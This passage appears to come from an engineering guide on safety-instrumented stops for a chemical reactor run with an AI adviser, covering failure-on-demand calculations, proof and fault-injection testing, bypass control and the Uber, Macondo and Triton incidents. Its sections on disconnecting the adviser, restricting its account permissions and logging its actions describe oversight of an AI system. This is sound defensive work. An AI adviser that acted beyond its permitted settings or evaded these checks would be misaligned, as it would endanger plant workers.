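The calculation covers only dangerous faults that stay hidden until a proof test or a real emergency. Engineers call their rate the *dangerous undetected failure rate*, λ. The reactor's feed valve, including its solenoid, has an illustrative λ of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 57 years. The *proof-test interval*, T, is one year, or 8,760 hours.

A valve that has just passed a thorough test has no hidden fault. The chance that it has developed one then grows steadily, reaching about λT, or 1.75%, just before the next test. A demand can come at any time of year, so the useful figure is the average, which is half of that:

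PFD = λT/2 = (2×10⁻⁶ × 8,760)/2 = 0.0088

The stop fails if the sensor, the logic solver or the valve fails, so their PFDs add up as long as they are small.

| Part of the stop path | λ per hour | PFD with yearly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor | 5×10⁻⁷ | 0.0022 |
| Logic solver | 1×10⁻⁷ | 0.0004 |
| One feed valve | 2×10⁻⁶ | 0.0088 |
| Whole path | 2.6×10⁻⁶ | 0.0114 |

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* also describes the average PFD as the fraction of time the safety function is down. For the reactor, an average PFD of 0.0114 means the trip wouldn't work for about 100 hours a year.

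Safety integrity levels (SILs) are bands of average PFD:

| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The reactor's stop path has a PFD of 0.0114, which is in the SIL 1 band and narrowly misses SIL 2. To qualify for either level, the path must also meet the standards' requirements for redundancy, design and management.

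The formula holds only if λ stays constant, each test finds every hidden fault, and technicians repair those faults immediately. The last assumption can matter a lot. If the reactor keeps running for one day a year while a technician repairs the trip, that day alone adds 1/365, or about 0.0027, to the trip's average unavailability.

The result also depends on where λ comes from. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, used operating experience from 54 facilities, mostly in the Norwegian oil and gas industry. Their failure rate for level sensors was more than double that in the 2013 edition, partly because they had more data and partly because level is hard to measure in some applications. They warn that manufacturers' figures often leave out faults from installation and operation. Their rate for temperature transmitters is about 1×10⁻⁷ per hour. The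 reactor's figure is five times higher, which leaves some room for local problems such as deposits on the sensor's sleeve.

### What a second valve adds

The valve accounts for about three quarters of the reactor's PFD. Suppose the owner fits a second shut-off valve in the same pipe, so that either can stop the feed. If the valves failed independently, the chance that both had failed by time *t* would be (λ*t*)². Averaged over the test interval, that chance would be (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001, which is 86 times lower than for one valve.

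Real valves share an air supply, a process fluid and often a technician. The *common-cause fraction*, β, is the share of one valve's hidden dangerous failures that disable the other valve too. The formula for the pair is then:

PFD = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The squared part covers separate failures of both valves, and the rest covers failures from a shared cause. With β at 10%, the two parts are 0.00008 and 0.00088. The pair is therefore about nine times less likely to fail on demand than one valve, not 86 times, and shared causes account for over 90% of its PFD. The whole path's PFD falls from 0.0114 to 0.0036, which is in SIL 2.

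This formula also assumes that both valves have the same λ, that technicians test them at the same time, and that closing either one is enough to stop the feed. If the reactor had two feed pipes with one valve in each, both valves would have to close, and their combined PFD would be roughly double that of a single valve.

A β of 10% may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest 12% for shutdown valves and 15% for process sensors, up from 5% and 6% in an earlier handbook, and conclude that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. Some installations recorded no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment, while others recorded a great many.

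For the reactor, raising β to 12% increases the total only from 0.0036 to 0.0038, because the single temperature sensor now contributes more than half of it. A third valve would therefore barely reduce the total, but a second trip sensor, with β at 15%, would cut it to 0.0017. Alternatively, the owner could keep one valve and test the whole path every six months, which would halve the original total from 0.0114 to 0.0057.

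These totals cover only shutting the feed. When the coolant pump has failed, the standby pump also has to start, which adds its PFD to the total. A pump that fails to start once in 100 attempts would raise the total from 0.0036 to 0.0136, which is worse than the original path with one valve.

### What the adviser does to the accident rate

The expected accident rate is the number of demands per year multiplied by the PFD. Suppose the owner will tolerate one accident per 1,000 years from a failure to shut the feed, which sets a target of 10⁻³ a year.

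| Situation | Demands per year | Accidents per year | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valve | 0.1 | 1.1×10⁻³ | No, narrowly |
| Two valves | 0.1 | 3.6×10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Two valves, and bad advice causes more demands | 1 | 3.6×10⁻³ | No |
| Two valves, but 1% of demands come from a sensor fault that also blinds the trip | 0.1 | 1.4×10⁻³ | No |

If bad advice raises the demand rate from one in ten years to one a year, the accident rate rises tenfold even though the stop path is as reliable as before. The path's PFD is still in the SIL 2 band, so the higher accident rate wouldn't show up in its SIL rating. To meet the target, the owner would have to get the PFD below 0.001, which means SIL 3, or keep demands below about one in three and a half years. Narrowing the range of settings the adviser may recommend is probably cheaper than building a SIL 3 stop.

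The multiplication also becomes less accurate at one demand a year. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate times the test interval should be far below 1, but here it equals 1. If two demands came in a year when the trip had a hidden fault, the multiplication would count two accidents, although the first would have revealed the fault. Counting only the first accident lowers the rate to about 2.6×10⁻³, which still misses the target. Above one demand a year, engineers treat the stop as a high-demand function and rate it by dangerous failures per hour instead of PFD.

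The last row of the table shows the cost of the shared thermometer that the audit of the reactor found. Of the 0.1 demands a year, 1% come from a fault in that thermometer. Those 0.001 demands a year all become accidents, because the trip can't see them. The other 0.099 demands meet a trip that fails 0.36% of the time:

0.001 + (0.099 × 0.0036) = 0.0014 accidents per year

Better valves can't bring the stop path within its reliability target, because the thermometer's probability of failure is already as high as the target allows for the whole path. More frequent tests wouldn't help much either, unless the fault developed slowly enough for a test to catch it before it caused trouble.

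Even 1% may be optimistic. The thermometer's dangerous fault rate of 5×10⁻⁷ per hour is about 0.0044 faults a year. If every such fault caused the controller to act on a false temperature and kept the trip from detecting the danger, this cause alone would produce accidents at more than four times the target rate.

### Why an adviser's demand rate is hard to estimate

Under IEC 61511, as under IEC 61508, an analyst may not assume that dangerous failures of an ordinary control system cause demands less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour. Kenexis says most companies round this to 0.1 per year.

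Ed Marszal of Kenexis calls the figure of about one failure per loop every ten years pessimistic, because a small plant with 100 control loops would then have ten failures a year. He defends it partly because people change ordinary controls without a formal review, for instance by switching a loop to manual and leaving it there. The figure is the boundary of SIL 1 for equipment that works continuously, so an owner who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming a SIL 1 controller and has to design, test and maintain it as one.

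The limit doesn't let an owner assume that the adviser causes fewer than 0.1 demands a year, but it doesn't justify assuming a rate as low as 0.1 either. The usual 0.1 is a generic assumption about conventional control loops, and those loops can all work perfectly while holding a bad setpoint that the adviser chose.

Unlike failures of worn parts, bad advice also doesn't occur at random. A model that mishandles a new supplier's raw material may cause no demands for three years and then four in the week after the first delivery. An average of more than one demand a year would describe neither period well. A new version of the model may have different weaknesses, so the old version's record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

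The adviser can also turn existing disturbances into demands without making any obvious mistake. A disturbance that used to peak 5 °C below the trip point will reach it once the adviser runs the mixture 5 °C hotter. Operators and fixed limits will stop some bad recommendations, but nobody can predict how many.

It takes years without a demand to show that demands are rare. If demands occurred at random at a steady rate of one a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. Three years without a demand therefore support a claim of less than one a year with 95% confidence, and a claim of less than 0.1 a year would take 30 years. Even if the ENEOS model had never caused a demand in its four years or so of routine service, that would support only a claim of less than about 0.75 a year.

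The owner can still treat the assumed rate as a limit and check actual demands against it. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, since replaced, required plants to record the demand rate on the safety system and monitor the cause of each demand (IEC, 2003). If the true rate is 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more demands in three years is only about 4%, so a second demand within that time would be a good reason to disconnect the adviser until someone has found the cause. Near misses give an earlier warning, so the owner should also count how often the temperature comes within a few degrees of the trip point.

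### Testing each device and the whole path

Tests should start with individual devices, so that if a later test fails, the connections between them are the likely cause. A technician checks the thermometer against a bath of known temperature and sends the logic solver signals just below and just above the trip point. Each feed valve has to close fully, within its time limit and without leaking.

Technicians have to test the two valves separately, because closing both together can stop the feed even if one has failed. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists poor testing of redundant channels among the reasons proof tests miss dangerous faults. Other faults go undetected because testing for them would destroy the part, expose workers to a hazard or require a shutdown.

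*Proof-test coverage* is the share of hidden dangerous faults that a test finds. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the example of a valve test with a timed closure and a visual inspection but no leak test. Internal leaks make up 15% of valve failures in its data, so the coverage is 85%. Foord and Howard quote handbook figures in which leaks make up 60%, and the same test would then find at most 40% of failures. Because the figures differ so much, the owner needs data for similar valves in similar service.

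Suppose the reactor's valve tests have 85% coverage, and the remaining faults stay hidden until technicians overhaul the valves after ten years. The effective test interval is then (0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 10) = 2.35 years, which raises the two-valve path's PFD from 0.0036 to 0.0051. At 0.1 demands a year, the reactor would still meet its target, but with less margin. In a similar example from the 61508 Association, with three sensors and two valves, imperfect tests lower the calculated risk reduction factor from 717 to 295.

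The next test covers the full path, from the liquid around the sensor to the flow through the valve. The technicians fill the reactor with water, heat the water past the trip point and time how long the feed takes to stop. The result should be close to the 26 seconds in the time budget. If they inject an electrical signal at the logic solver instead, they miss the thermometer's 10-second lag and measure only 16 seconds.

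The full test can reveal mistakes that tests of individual devices miss. For example, in a plant with two reactors, an electrician might swap two cables, so that heating reactor A closes reactor B's valve. The thermometer, logic solver and valve would still pass their own tests. The technicians should also check that the coolant valve opens, the stirrer keeps running and the stop holds until somebody resets it.

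Recording the measured stop time is more useful than recording only a pass. If the stop took 26 seconds last year and takes 34 this year, it still meets the deadline, but the valve may be starting to stick.

A valve that closes easily when tested with water may stick in service if the reactants leave a residue on its stem. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) points out that only tests in real conditions can be considered complete, and that these may create more hazards than they prevent. Starting a runaway reaction to test the trip would be too dangerous, but a planned shutdown at the end of a batch is a reasonable compromise, because the valves can close against the real fluid when little unreacted material remains.

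### Partial valve strokes

Fully closing a valve to test it interrupts production, so plants sometimes close it only part of the way. In a *partial-stroke test*, the safety system briefly releases the valve, checks that it moves perhaps 10%, and reopens it. This can detect a stuck valve or a solenoid that doesn't release the air holding the valve open, but not a valve that leaks when closed.

HSE gives an example of a valve with a dangerous failure rate of 0.016 a year and a full test every four years. Its PFD is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032. Partial strokes every three months would find faults that make up 0.009 of the yearly rate, and the other 0.007 would wait for the full test:

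PFD = (0.009 × 0.25)/2 + (0.007 × 4)/2 = 0.015

The partial strokes cut the PFD by more than half. Running them every hour would hardly lower it further, because the faults they can't detect contribute 0.014 alone.

On the reactor, partial strokes would be most useful for the second valve, which stays fully open between shutdowns. The original feed valve moves all the time as the controller adjusts the flow, but those movements don't test its safety solenoid. A partial stroke can overshoot and close the valve completely, so operators should run the test only when a full stop would be safe.

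### Injected faults

In *fault injection*, testers deliberately break something and check the response. This matters most for parts that have to work when something else has already failed. With water in the reactor, the tests might include these:

| Injected fault | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the trip thermometer | The feed shuts because the signal is out of range |
| Freeze the trip thermometer's reading while the water warms | An alarm sounds when it differs from the controller's reading by 3 °C |
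| Hold one feed valve open, then trigger a stop | The other valve shuts off the feed within the time limit |
| Cut the air supply | Both feed valves close and the coolant valve opens |
| Cut the main power, then restore it | The feed shuts and stays shut until somebody resets the stop |
| Make the controller demand 80% feed during a stop | The feed stays shut |

Testers should create the physical fault when they can do so safely. Wen and Tan's emergency stop for vehicles, for example, responded correctly when they set an internal fault flag, but that result didn't show that the system's self-tests would detect a damaged processor.

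The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 required documented fault-injection tests before an owner could use a general-purpose controller in a SIL 2 function based on its service record. The same list of conditions excluded controllers that use artificial intelligence.

### Stops and disconnects while the adviser is busy

In the remaining tests, the testers make the adviser as busy as it could ever be, for instance by having it recalculate continuously while it downloads an update and floods the network with data. They then trigger process stops and compare the slowest response with the slowest when the adviser is off. If the stop has its own relay and wiring, the times should match. A clear difference means that the stop and the adviser still share something.

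The standards support this kind of test, though they don't mention advisers. IEC required plants to confirm that unwanted interactions with the control system and other connected systems don't affect the safety system.

Heavy load also makes rare timing faults easier to find. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a book on writing programs that run simultaneously, calculates that if a fault appears in 1% of runs, it takes 458 runs without a failure to be 99% confident that the fault is gone. If a targeted test makes the fault appear in 30% of runs, 13 failure-free runs are enough. Those 13 runs test for only that fault, so they don't show that the stop has a low PFD.

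The adviser disconnect needs its own test, at random times that a computer can pick. Operators tend to choose calm moments, but a real disconnect may come while the feed is increasing or a tank changeover is half finished. After each disconnect, the testers check all five steps of the handover, from blocking new advice to telling the operator who is in control.

Randomly timed tests can still miss a fault that appears only briefly. Suppose the disconnect fails only during the 2 seconds in every 10 minutes when the controller is accepting a new setting. Testers would need about 900 random disconnects for a 95% chance of hitting those 2 seconds at least once. They should therefore also test at moments they suspect, such as the instant an operator approves a recommendation. They can run most of these tests with the real controller connected to a simulated reactor, and repeat a few on the plant.

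### How many successful stops are enough

To show with 95% confidence that the stop's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 0.01, it must pass 299 tests without a failure, the same number as an AI monitor that has to catch every test runaway. A stop with a PFD of exactly 0.01 would pass 298 tests in a row with a probability of 0.99²⁹⁸, or 5.004%, just above the 5% limit. With 299 tests, the probability is 4.954%. Showing a PFD below 0.001 takes 2,995 tests without a failure. If one test fails, showing a PFD below 0.01 is still possible but takes 473 tests in total.

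After a failure, an owner may want to repair the fault and restart the count from zero, but this can be too lenient. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more conservative to keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. If the failure came in the tenth test, restarting the count would take 299 more tests, while keeping the failure in it would take 463 more. If the failure came in the 200th test, restarting would take more tests, so a cautious owner can use whichever rule requires more.

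The count is meaningful only if the tests resemble real demands. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that testers of safety software should choose cases at random, each with the same probability as in real operation. If the logic solver receives the same temperature curve 299 times, it will probably respond the same way each time. The tests then give little evidence of how it would respond to a faster rise, a noisy signal or a power dip during the stop.

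The tests should also be independent, or the analysis has to allow for any dependence between them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a way to check how much doubts about independence reduce confidence in a reliability claim.

For valves, the timing of the tests matters even more. The PFD in the calculation comes mainly from faults that develop during the months between tests. If a technician closes the feed valve 299 times in a week, it has no time to stick between tests. A week of successful closures is good evidence against a design fault that blocks one stop in 20, but weak evidence that the valve will close after standing open for 11 months.

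Maintenance records can provide better evidence. A company that tests 30 valves of the same type, in similar service, once a year gets 300 results in ten years, each after a year of normal use. The technicians have to record how each valve behaved the first time it moved, before they clean or grease it, because a valve that closes only after cleaning would have failed a real demand.

### Faults that neither calculation nor counting reveals

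A stop can pass all 299 tests and still act too late. If the adviser has raised the feed rate and nobody has lowered the trip point, the valves will close reliably but at too high a temperature. The PFD will still be correct, because it is the chance that the stop fails to do what its specification requires, and the specification still contains the old trip point.

Calculation and testing also miss hazards left out of the hazard analysis. If the analysis omitted a cold mixture full of unreacted material, the specification has no trip for it, so there is no PFD to calculate and nothing to test. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 acknowledged the related limit that engineers can judge many *systematic* causes of failure, such as design errors, only qualitatively.

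Software errors can also escape both calculation and testing. The logic solver's λ covers random hardware faults, not a programming mistake that appears only when a power dip and a reset coincide. Testing will reveal that mistake only if someone thinks to try the combination or hits it by chance.

A faulty test instrument can also hide a calibration error in the stop path. If a technician calibrates the trip thermometer against a reference instrument that reads 15 °C too low, then uses the same instrument for the proof test, the two readings will agree. The technician will record a pass, even though the trip will act 15 °C above the intended temperature.

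Engineers have to look for these faults in other ways. Someone who didn't design the stop can review the hazard list and compare the trip points with the adviser's current operating range. Engineers can also check the reference instrument against a second one. They should investigate every real trip, even if the stop worked, because some hidden faults appear only in real demands, as *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) assumes in its model. For example, if the feed valves closed in 15 seconds but the temperature kept rising for two minutes longer than predicted, the time budget was wrong even though the equipment worked.

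## How stop paths are disabled in service

A stop path that passed every test may not work a few months later. Somebody may have bypassed a trip and forgotten about it, a valve may have begun to stick, or the adviser may have moved the reactor into conditions that the tests didn't cover. Most of these problems leave detectable signs.

| What disables the stop | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A bypass stays in place | An entry on the bypass list is past its end time | A time limit, a display at the console and a check at every shift change |
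| Staff defeat a trip after false stops | Delays get longer, trip points rise, or the same instrument needs one bypass after another | Find the cause of each false stop; review every change to a delay or limit |
| Parts wear out unseen | A valve closes more slowly, or two thermometers drift apart | Proof tests on schedule, with measured values on record |
| The process changes | The temperature rises faster than the time budget assumes, or comes near the trip point more often | A new time budget before any change to feed, raw material or cooling |
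| Somebody updates the software or the model | The version number changes, or the same readings lead to different advice | Trials away from the plant, then a retest before the update goes into service |
| An attacker gets in | The plant stops for no known reason, or a safety controller accepts changes when nobody is working on it | A separate safety network, a key switch and an alarm on its position |

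### Bypasses that outlast their purpose

A *bypass* deliberately disables part of the stop path, usually temporarily. Plants need bypasses. For example, warming the trip thermometer to test it while the reactor is running would shut off the feed, so a technician bypasses the trip first.

Bypasses become dangerous when people get used to them. In 2008 a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), operators were dealing with several equipment problems during start-up and failed to fill the vessel with solvent first. An interlock should have kept them from adding methomyl, a highly reactive chemical, but staff had bypassed it, as they had in earlier operations with managers' knowledge. The bypass probably seemed harmless because nobody had needed the interlock in those earlier operations.

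Even a properly approved bypass makes the stop less reliable. With two feed valves, the reactor's stop path has a PFD of 0.0036. If a bypass disables the whole path for 60 hours a year and nothing replaces it, the PFD rises by 60/8,760, or 0.0068, to 0.0104, which is no longer in the SIL 2 band. At 0.1 demands a year, the accident rate then just exceeds the target of one in 1,000 years. To meet the target, such bypasses can total at most about 56 hours a year.

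Sixty hours is a real limit at a real plant. Deshpande, in *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*, describes the procedure at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, the same site that later tried Honeywell's AI warnings. An operator who suspects a faulty instrument there has to:

1. Confirm the fault from other signs, because the instrument may be right and the process in trouble.
2. Put substitute measures in place. For a tank with a faulty overfill trip, these include watching the level throughout filling and comparing it with the flow.
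3. Post the authorisation form at the control console, record the bypass in the shift books and tell the next shift about it.
4. Remove the bypass within 60 hours, or five shifts. Keeping it longer takes a new approval, and after that a long-term plan that gives equivalent protection.

The refinery never allows a bypass during an upset whose cause is unknown. It also replaced its paper forms with electronic ones, because paper copies in different places could show different statuses for the same bypass.

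An AI adviser makes the first step harder. If it reports that the trip thermometer is faulty, that is a reason to send a technician, but it doesn't confirm the fault, since a real runaway would also produce an unusual reading. While any trip is out of action, the plant should disconnect the adviser and run on its fallback settings, with the feed at 50%, so that the reactor is less likely to need that trip.

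### What false stops lead people to do

Crews learn to distrust a trip when they see false stops. The AI monitor described earlier would cause about five false stops a year, and an operator could work with it for a decade without seeing it prevent anything. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to compare an AI system's expected false positives with the base rate of true ones, which would reveal this problem before anyone installed the monitor.

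People usually respond by raising the limit a little or adding a delay rather than removing the trip, and each change looks reasonable. Suppose a programmer makes the reactor's temperature trip wait 30 seconds to confirm a high reading. A test at the normal feed rate would pass, because the feed valve would close 146 seconds after a coolant pump failure, well before the assumed deadline of 200 seconds. At the highest feed rate, the valve would close at 101 seconds, one second after the 100-second deadline for that rate.

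Removing the cause of the false stops is better. With three trip thermometers and a rule that any two high readings stop the reactor, one faulty thermometer can neither cause a stop nor prevent one. This requires two more thermometers but does not change the response time.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the car came to have no effective automatic stop.

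The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both worked when a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's system took over. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

Uber's system could brake too, but if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, it held the brakes back for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid false alarms. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the system didn't warn the operator that the delay had started. If gentler braking could still prevent the collision afterwards, the system braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.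 It wasn't designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object; each change discards the record of her movement |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes |
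| 0.2 s | The alert sounds |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at about 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The car travelled nearly 19 metres in the second that the system withheld braking. Full braking could have stopped it in about 21 metres.

That left the operator, who had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calls this a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which is closely related to automation bias, and names her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

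Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, so the true number of misses may be lower. The result still suggests that the disabled system was far more effective than the one that replaced it.

Uber's cars had no automatic stop that was guaranteed to work whenever the AI was in control. They would have passed an ordinary brake test with a person at the wheel. In a sense they also passed their test drives, since they had travelled that route about 50,000 times. A closed-track test would have revealed the problem if the computer had been driving, a dummy had crossed away from a crosswalk and the operator had been told not to intervene. Because Uber's engineers had designed the system this way, a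 hazard review could have found the problem without any test. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available under computer control.

For the reactor, this means testing each trip in every operating mode, including A2 if the plant ever uses it, without help from anyone in the control room. A trip that works only while an operator is in charge leaves the plant unprotected when no operator is, which is when the trip is needed more.

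### The Macondo blowout

The Uber car was designed without a stop. The Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico had a stop and a backup, but both had hidden faults.

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas rose from the well and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. A *blowout preventer*, a stack of large valves for sealing the well, stood on the sea bed. Its last resort was the *blind shear ram*, a pair of blades that cut through the drill pipe and close the well. An automatic "deadman" system was meant to fire the ram if the rig lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure. Either of two control pods, blue and yellow, could fire it.

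The CSB found wiring faults in both pods. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires falsely indicated that the rig's power and communications had failed. The pod therefore ran on its battery while waiting for hydraulic pressure to fall, and drained the battery before the accident.

In the yellow pod, the valve that operated the ram had two coils, either of which could open it. Somebody had wired them to work against each other, so the valve stayed shut when both received power. Each coil had its own electronics and battery, and one of those batteries had probably failed too. The other coil, unopposed, opened the valve. If a technician had replaced only the dead battery, the yellow pod would probably have failed as well.

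So the ram probably did fire, but it didn't seal the well. A few minutes earlier, the crew had closed another valve around the drill pipe, which stopped the flow for a while. The pressure inside the pipe was then much higher than outside, and the CSB calculates that this difference helped buckle the pipe and push it off centre, so that part of it lay beyond the ends of the blades. The ram punctured the pipe without cutting all the way through, and the flow resumed. Other investigators have suggested different sequences, including one in which the ram closed two days later. The CSB considers its own account the most likely but can't rule the others out.

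The blind shear ram had another weakness, though it didn't matter on the day. For most of the drilling, the crew used a thicker pipe, 6⅝ inches across, which the ram couldn't reliably cut, and at least one senior supervisor knew this. The ram had cut the thicker pipe once, in 2003, but one success didn't show that it could do so reliably. The company's workaround was to cut the pipe with a different ram before closing the blind shear ram, but the deadman system couldn't make that first cut.

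Nothing guaranteed that each pod could fire the ram alone, or that the ram could seal the well in the conditions it might meet. Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed either problem.

- **The pods.** No rule required a test of the deadman system at the time. Later rules do, but a test that cuts power and pressure and checks that the ram closes needs only one working pod to pass. The manufacturer's factory test runs each of the four sets of electronics separately and would have exposed the faulty wiring. The crew's weekly tests could use a low-pressure command to close the ram, while the deadman system used a high-pressure one through a different valve.
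- **The ram.** Crews don't normally test a shear ram by cutting pipe, because that can damage the blades. They close it with no pipe inside. Only a comparison of the ram's rated capacity with the pipe, its position and the well pressure could have shown the limits.

No AI was involved at Macondo, but the same problem with backups applies to AI-advised systems. Technicians therefore have to test the reactor's two feed valves separately, and do the same for the automatic trigger and the switch of an adviser disconnect. The yellow pod also shows why they need to test after a repair, even when the new part is identical to the old one.

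Operating records can show wear before it disables a backup. *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, includes methods for updating failure rates and test intervals as experience builds up. Suppose the reactor's owner has 30 feed valves of the same type across the site. At the assumed failure rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, technicians should find about one hidden failure in two years. If that rate is right, the chance of finding four or more is only about 2%. If the true rate matched four failures, the PFD of the reactor's two-valve path would double to about 0.007.

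### The Triton attack

In 2017, intruders broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) says they moved through the business and plant networks to the safety controllers and installed malware known as Triton. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

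According to an American indictment, the malware was meant to keep the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal. But it contained errors, and the safety controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* reports two such emergency shutdowns. No court has tested these allegations.

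The plant was lucky that the fault led to a stop. It had no guarantee against someone changing the safety controllers without authority and without the operators' knowledge. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent this, and they accepted new programs only when the key was in the "program" position. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that some of the controllers were already running in that position, so the switch did not protect them.

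A proof test would probably not have found this, because it checks whether the trip works on the day of the test, and a controller in program mode can still trip. Someone could have found the problem in a minute by walking to the cabinet and looking at the key. The FBI recommends regular checks of the keys, an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode, and a safety network with no connection to any other. Where other systems need data from the safety controllers, a one-way gateway can send it out.

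The first shutdown was also a warning, but nothing the plant did afterward removed the intruders, who were still active weeks later. Plants often record an unexplained shutdown as false once the equipment passes its tests. It is safer to keep the case open until somebody has found a cause and, if the safety controller was at fault, compared its software with the approved version.

Trend Micro describes a 2026 warning from the FBI, CISA and other US agencies about attackers who alter the logic in industrial controllers and, in some cases, what operators see on their screens. The agencies tell owners of one maker's controllers to put the physical mode switch in the run position, according to the text in Red Sky Alliance's *CISA Alert Code*.

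Triton didn't involve AI either. An AI adviser would matter in such an attack because people might treat it as a second opinion, but if the temperature reading were falsified, the adviser and the screen would both be wrong. A simple gauge on the vessel, not wired to any other equipment, is a better check.

### Logs, reviews and retests

Together with bypass control, a log and a review of every change can catch most of these problems.

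The log should cover every demand, false stop, near miss and adviser disconnect. Each entry needs the time, the trigger, each device's response time, the adviser's version and its last recommendation. CISA and ASD's ACSC also want the AI to have its own identity in the logs, so an investigator can tell whether the AI, a person or an ordinary machine changed a setting. Each entry stays open until someone records the cause.

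Patterns across the log matter more than single entries. Suppose the reactor has three stops in four months, and the shift supervisors blame a noisy thermometer each time, but all three stops came within an hour of a feed increase that the adviser had recommended. The thermometer may be noisy, but the reactor is also running closer to its limit, and reducing the noise would hide that.

Any change to the model, its permissions or the process must be reviewed first. Bayer's explosion happened as operators restarted the unit after a long outage to upgrade its control system, and the CSB found that the company had not applied its standard pre-start-up safety review to that system. With an AI adviser, new training data, a new prompt if the adviser uses a language model, and a wider range of permitted settings must all count as changes, even if the program stays the same. Suppliers should tell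 owners when they discover that a model can give improper advice, as the cyber-security agencies recommend, and such a notice should start a review without waiting for the next update.

The retest depends on what has changed:

| Change | Repeat at least |
|---|---|
| Model version, training data or prompt | Replay of past batches, disconnect tests, and process stops with the adviser under full load |
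| Permissions | An attempt to send each forbidden command from the adviser's account |
| Feed range, raw material or cooling | Time budget, trip points and fallback settings |
| A device in the stop path | A test of that device alone, then of the full path |

Some changes are made without paperwork, so HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls for periodic inspections that look for unexpected modifications as well as deterioration. On the reactor, an engineer could compare the trip points, delays, account permissions and key positions with the approved list once a month.

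### A change review for the reactor's adviser

The reactor's adviser works at A1. Suppose its supplier offers version 5 to replace version 4. The supplier has retrained the model on the past year's batches, some of which used raw material from a new source. The supplier also asks the plant to raise the feed limit from 80% to 90% and to let the adviser change alarm limits directly.

The process engineer starts with the time budget and finds that the new raw material reacts faster than the old one, which is unrelated to the update. The plant has been using the new material for two months without reviewing the change, because the purchasing department had treated it as the same product.

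The engineer recalculates what happens if the coolant pump fails, measuring all times from the failure. The deadline applies to both shutting off the feed and restoring the cooling.

| Feed and raw material | Trip point reached | Feed shut | Deadline | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, old material | 45 s | 71 s | 100 s | 29 s |
| 80%, new material | 36 s | 62 s | 80 s | 18 s |
| 90%, new material | 30 s | 56 s | 67 s | 11 s |

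The plant requires a margin of at least 15 seconds, to allow for a valve that slows with age. The second row meets this requirement, but the third doesn't. The second row also applies to version 4, so rejecting the update would not have restored the lost 11 seconds.

The completed review reads as follows:

| Question | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May the feed limit rise to 90%? | The margin would be 11 s | No; the limit stays at 80% |
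| Does the new version run the reactor closer to the trip point? | In a simulated replay of 400 past batches, the temperature came within 5 °C of the trip point in 4 batches with version 4 and 22 with version 5 | Raise the minimum coolant flow the adviser may recommend; the repeat gives 5 batches |
| May the adviser change alarm limits? | A later alarm would leave operators less time to act | No; it may propose a change to an engineer |
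| Can the adviser's account do anything else it shouldn't? | The installer had given it permission to write to the control system | Remove the permission; all forbidden commands then fail |
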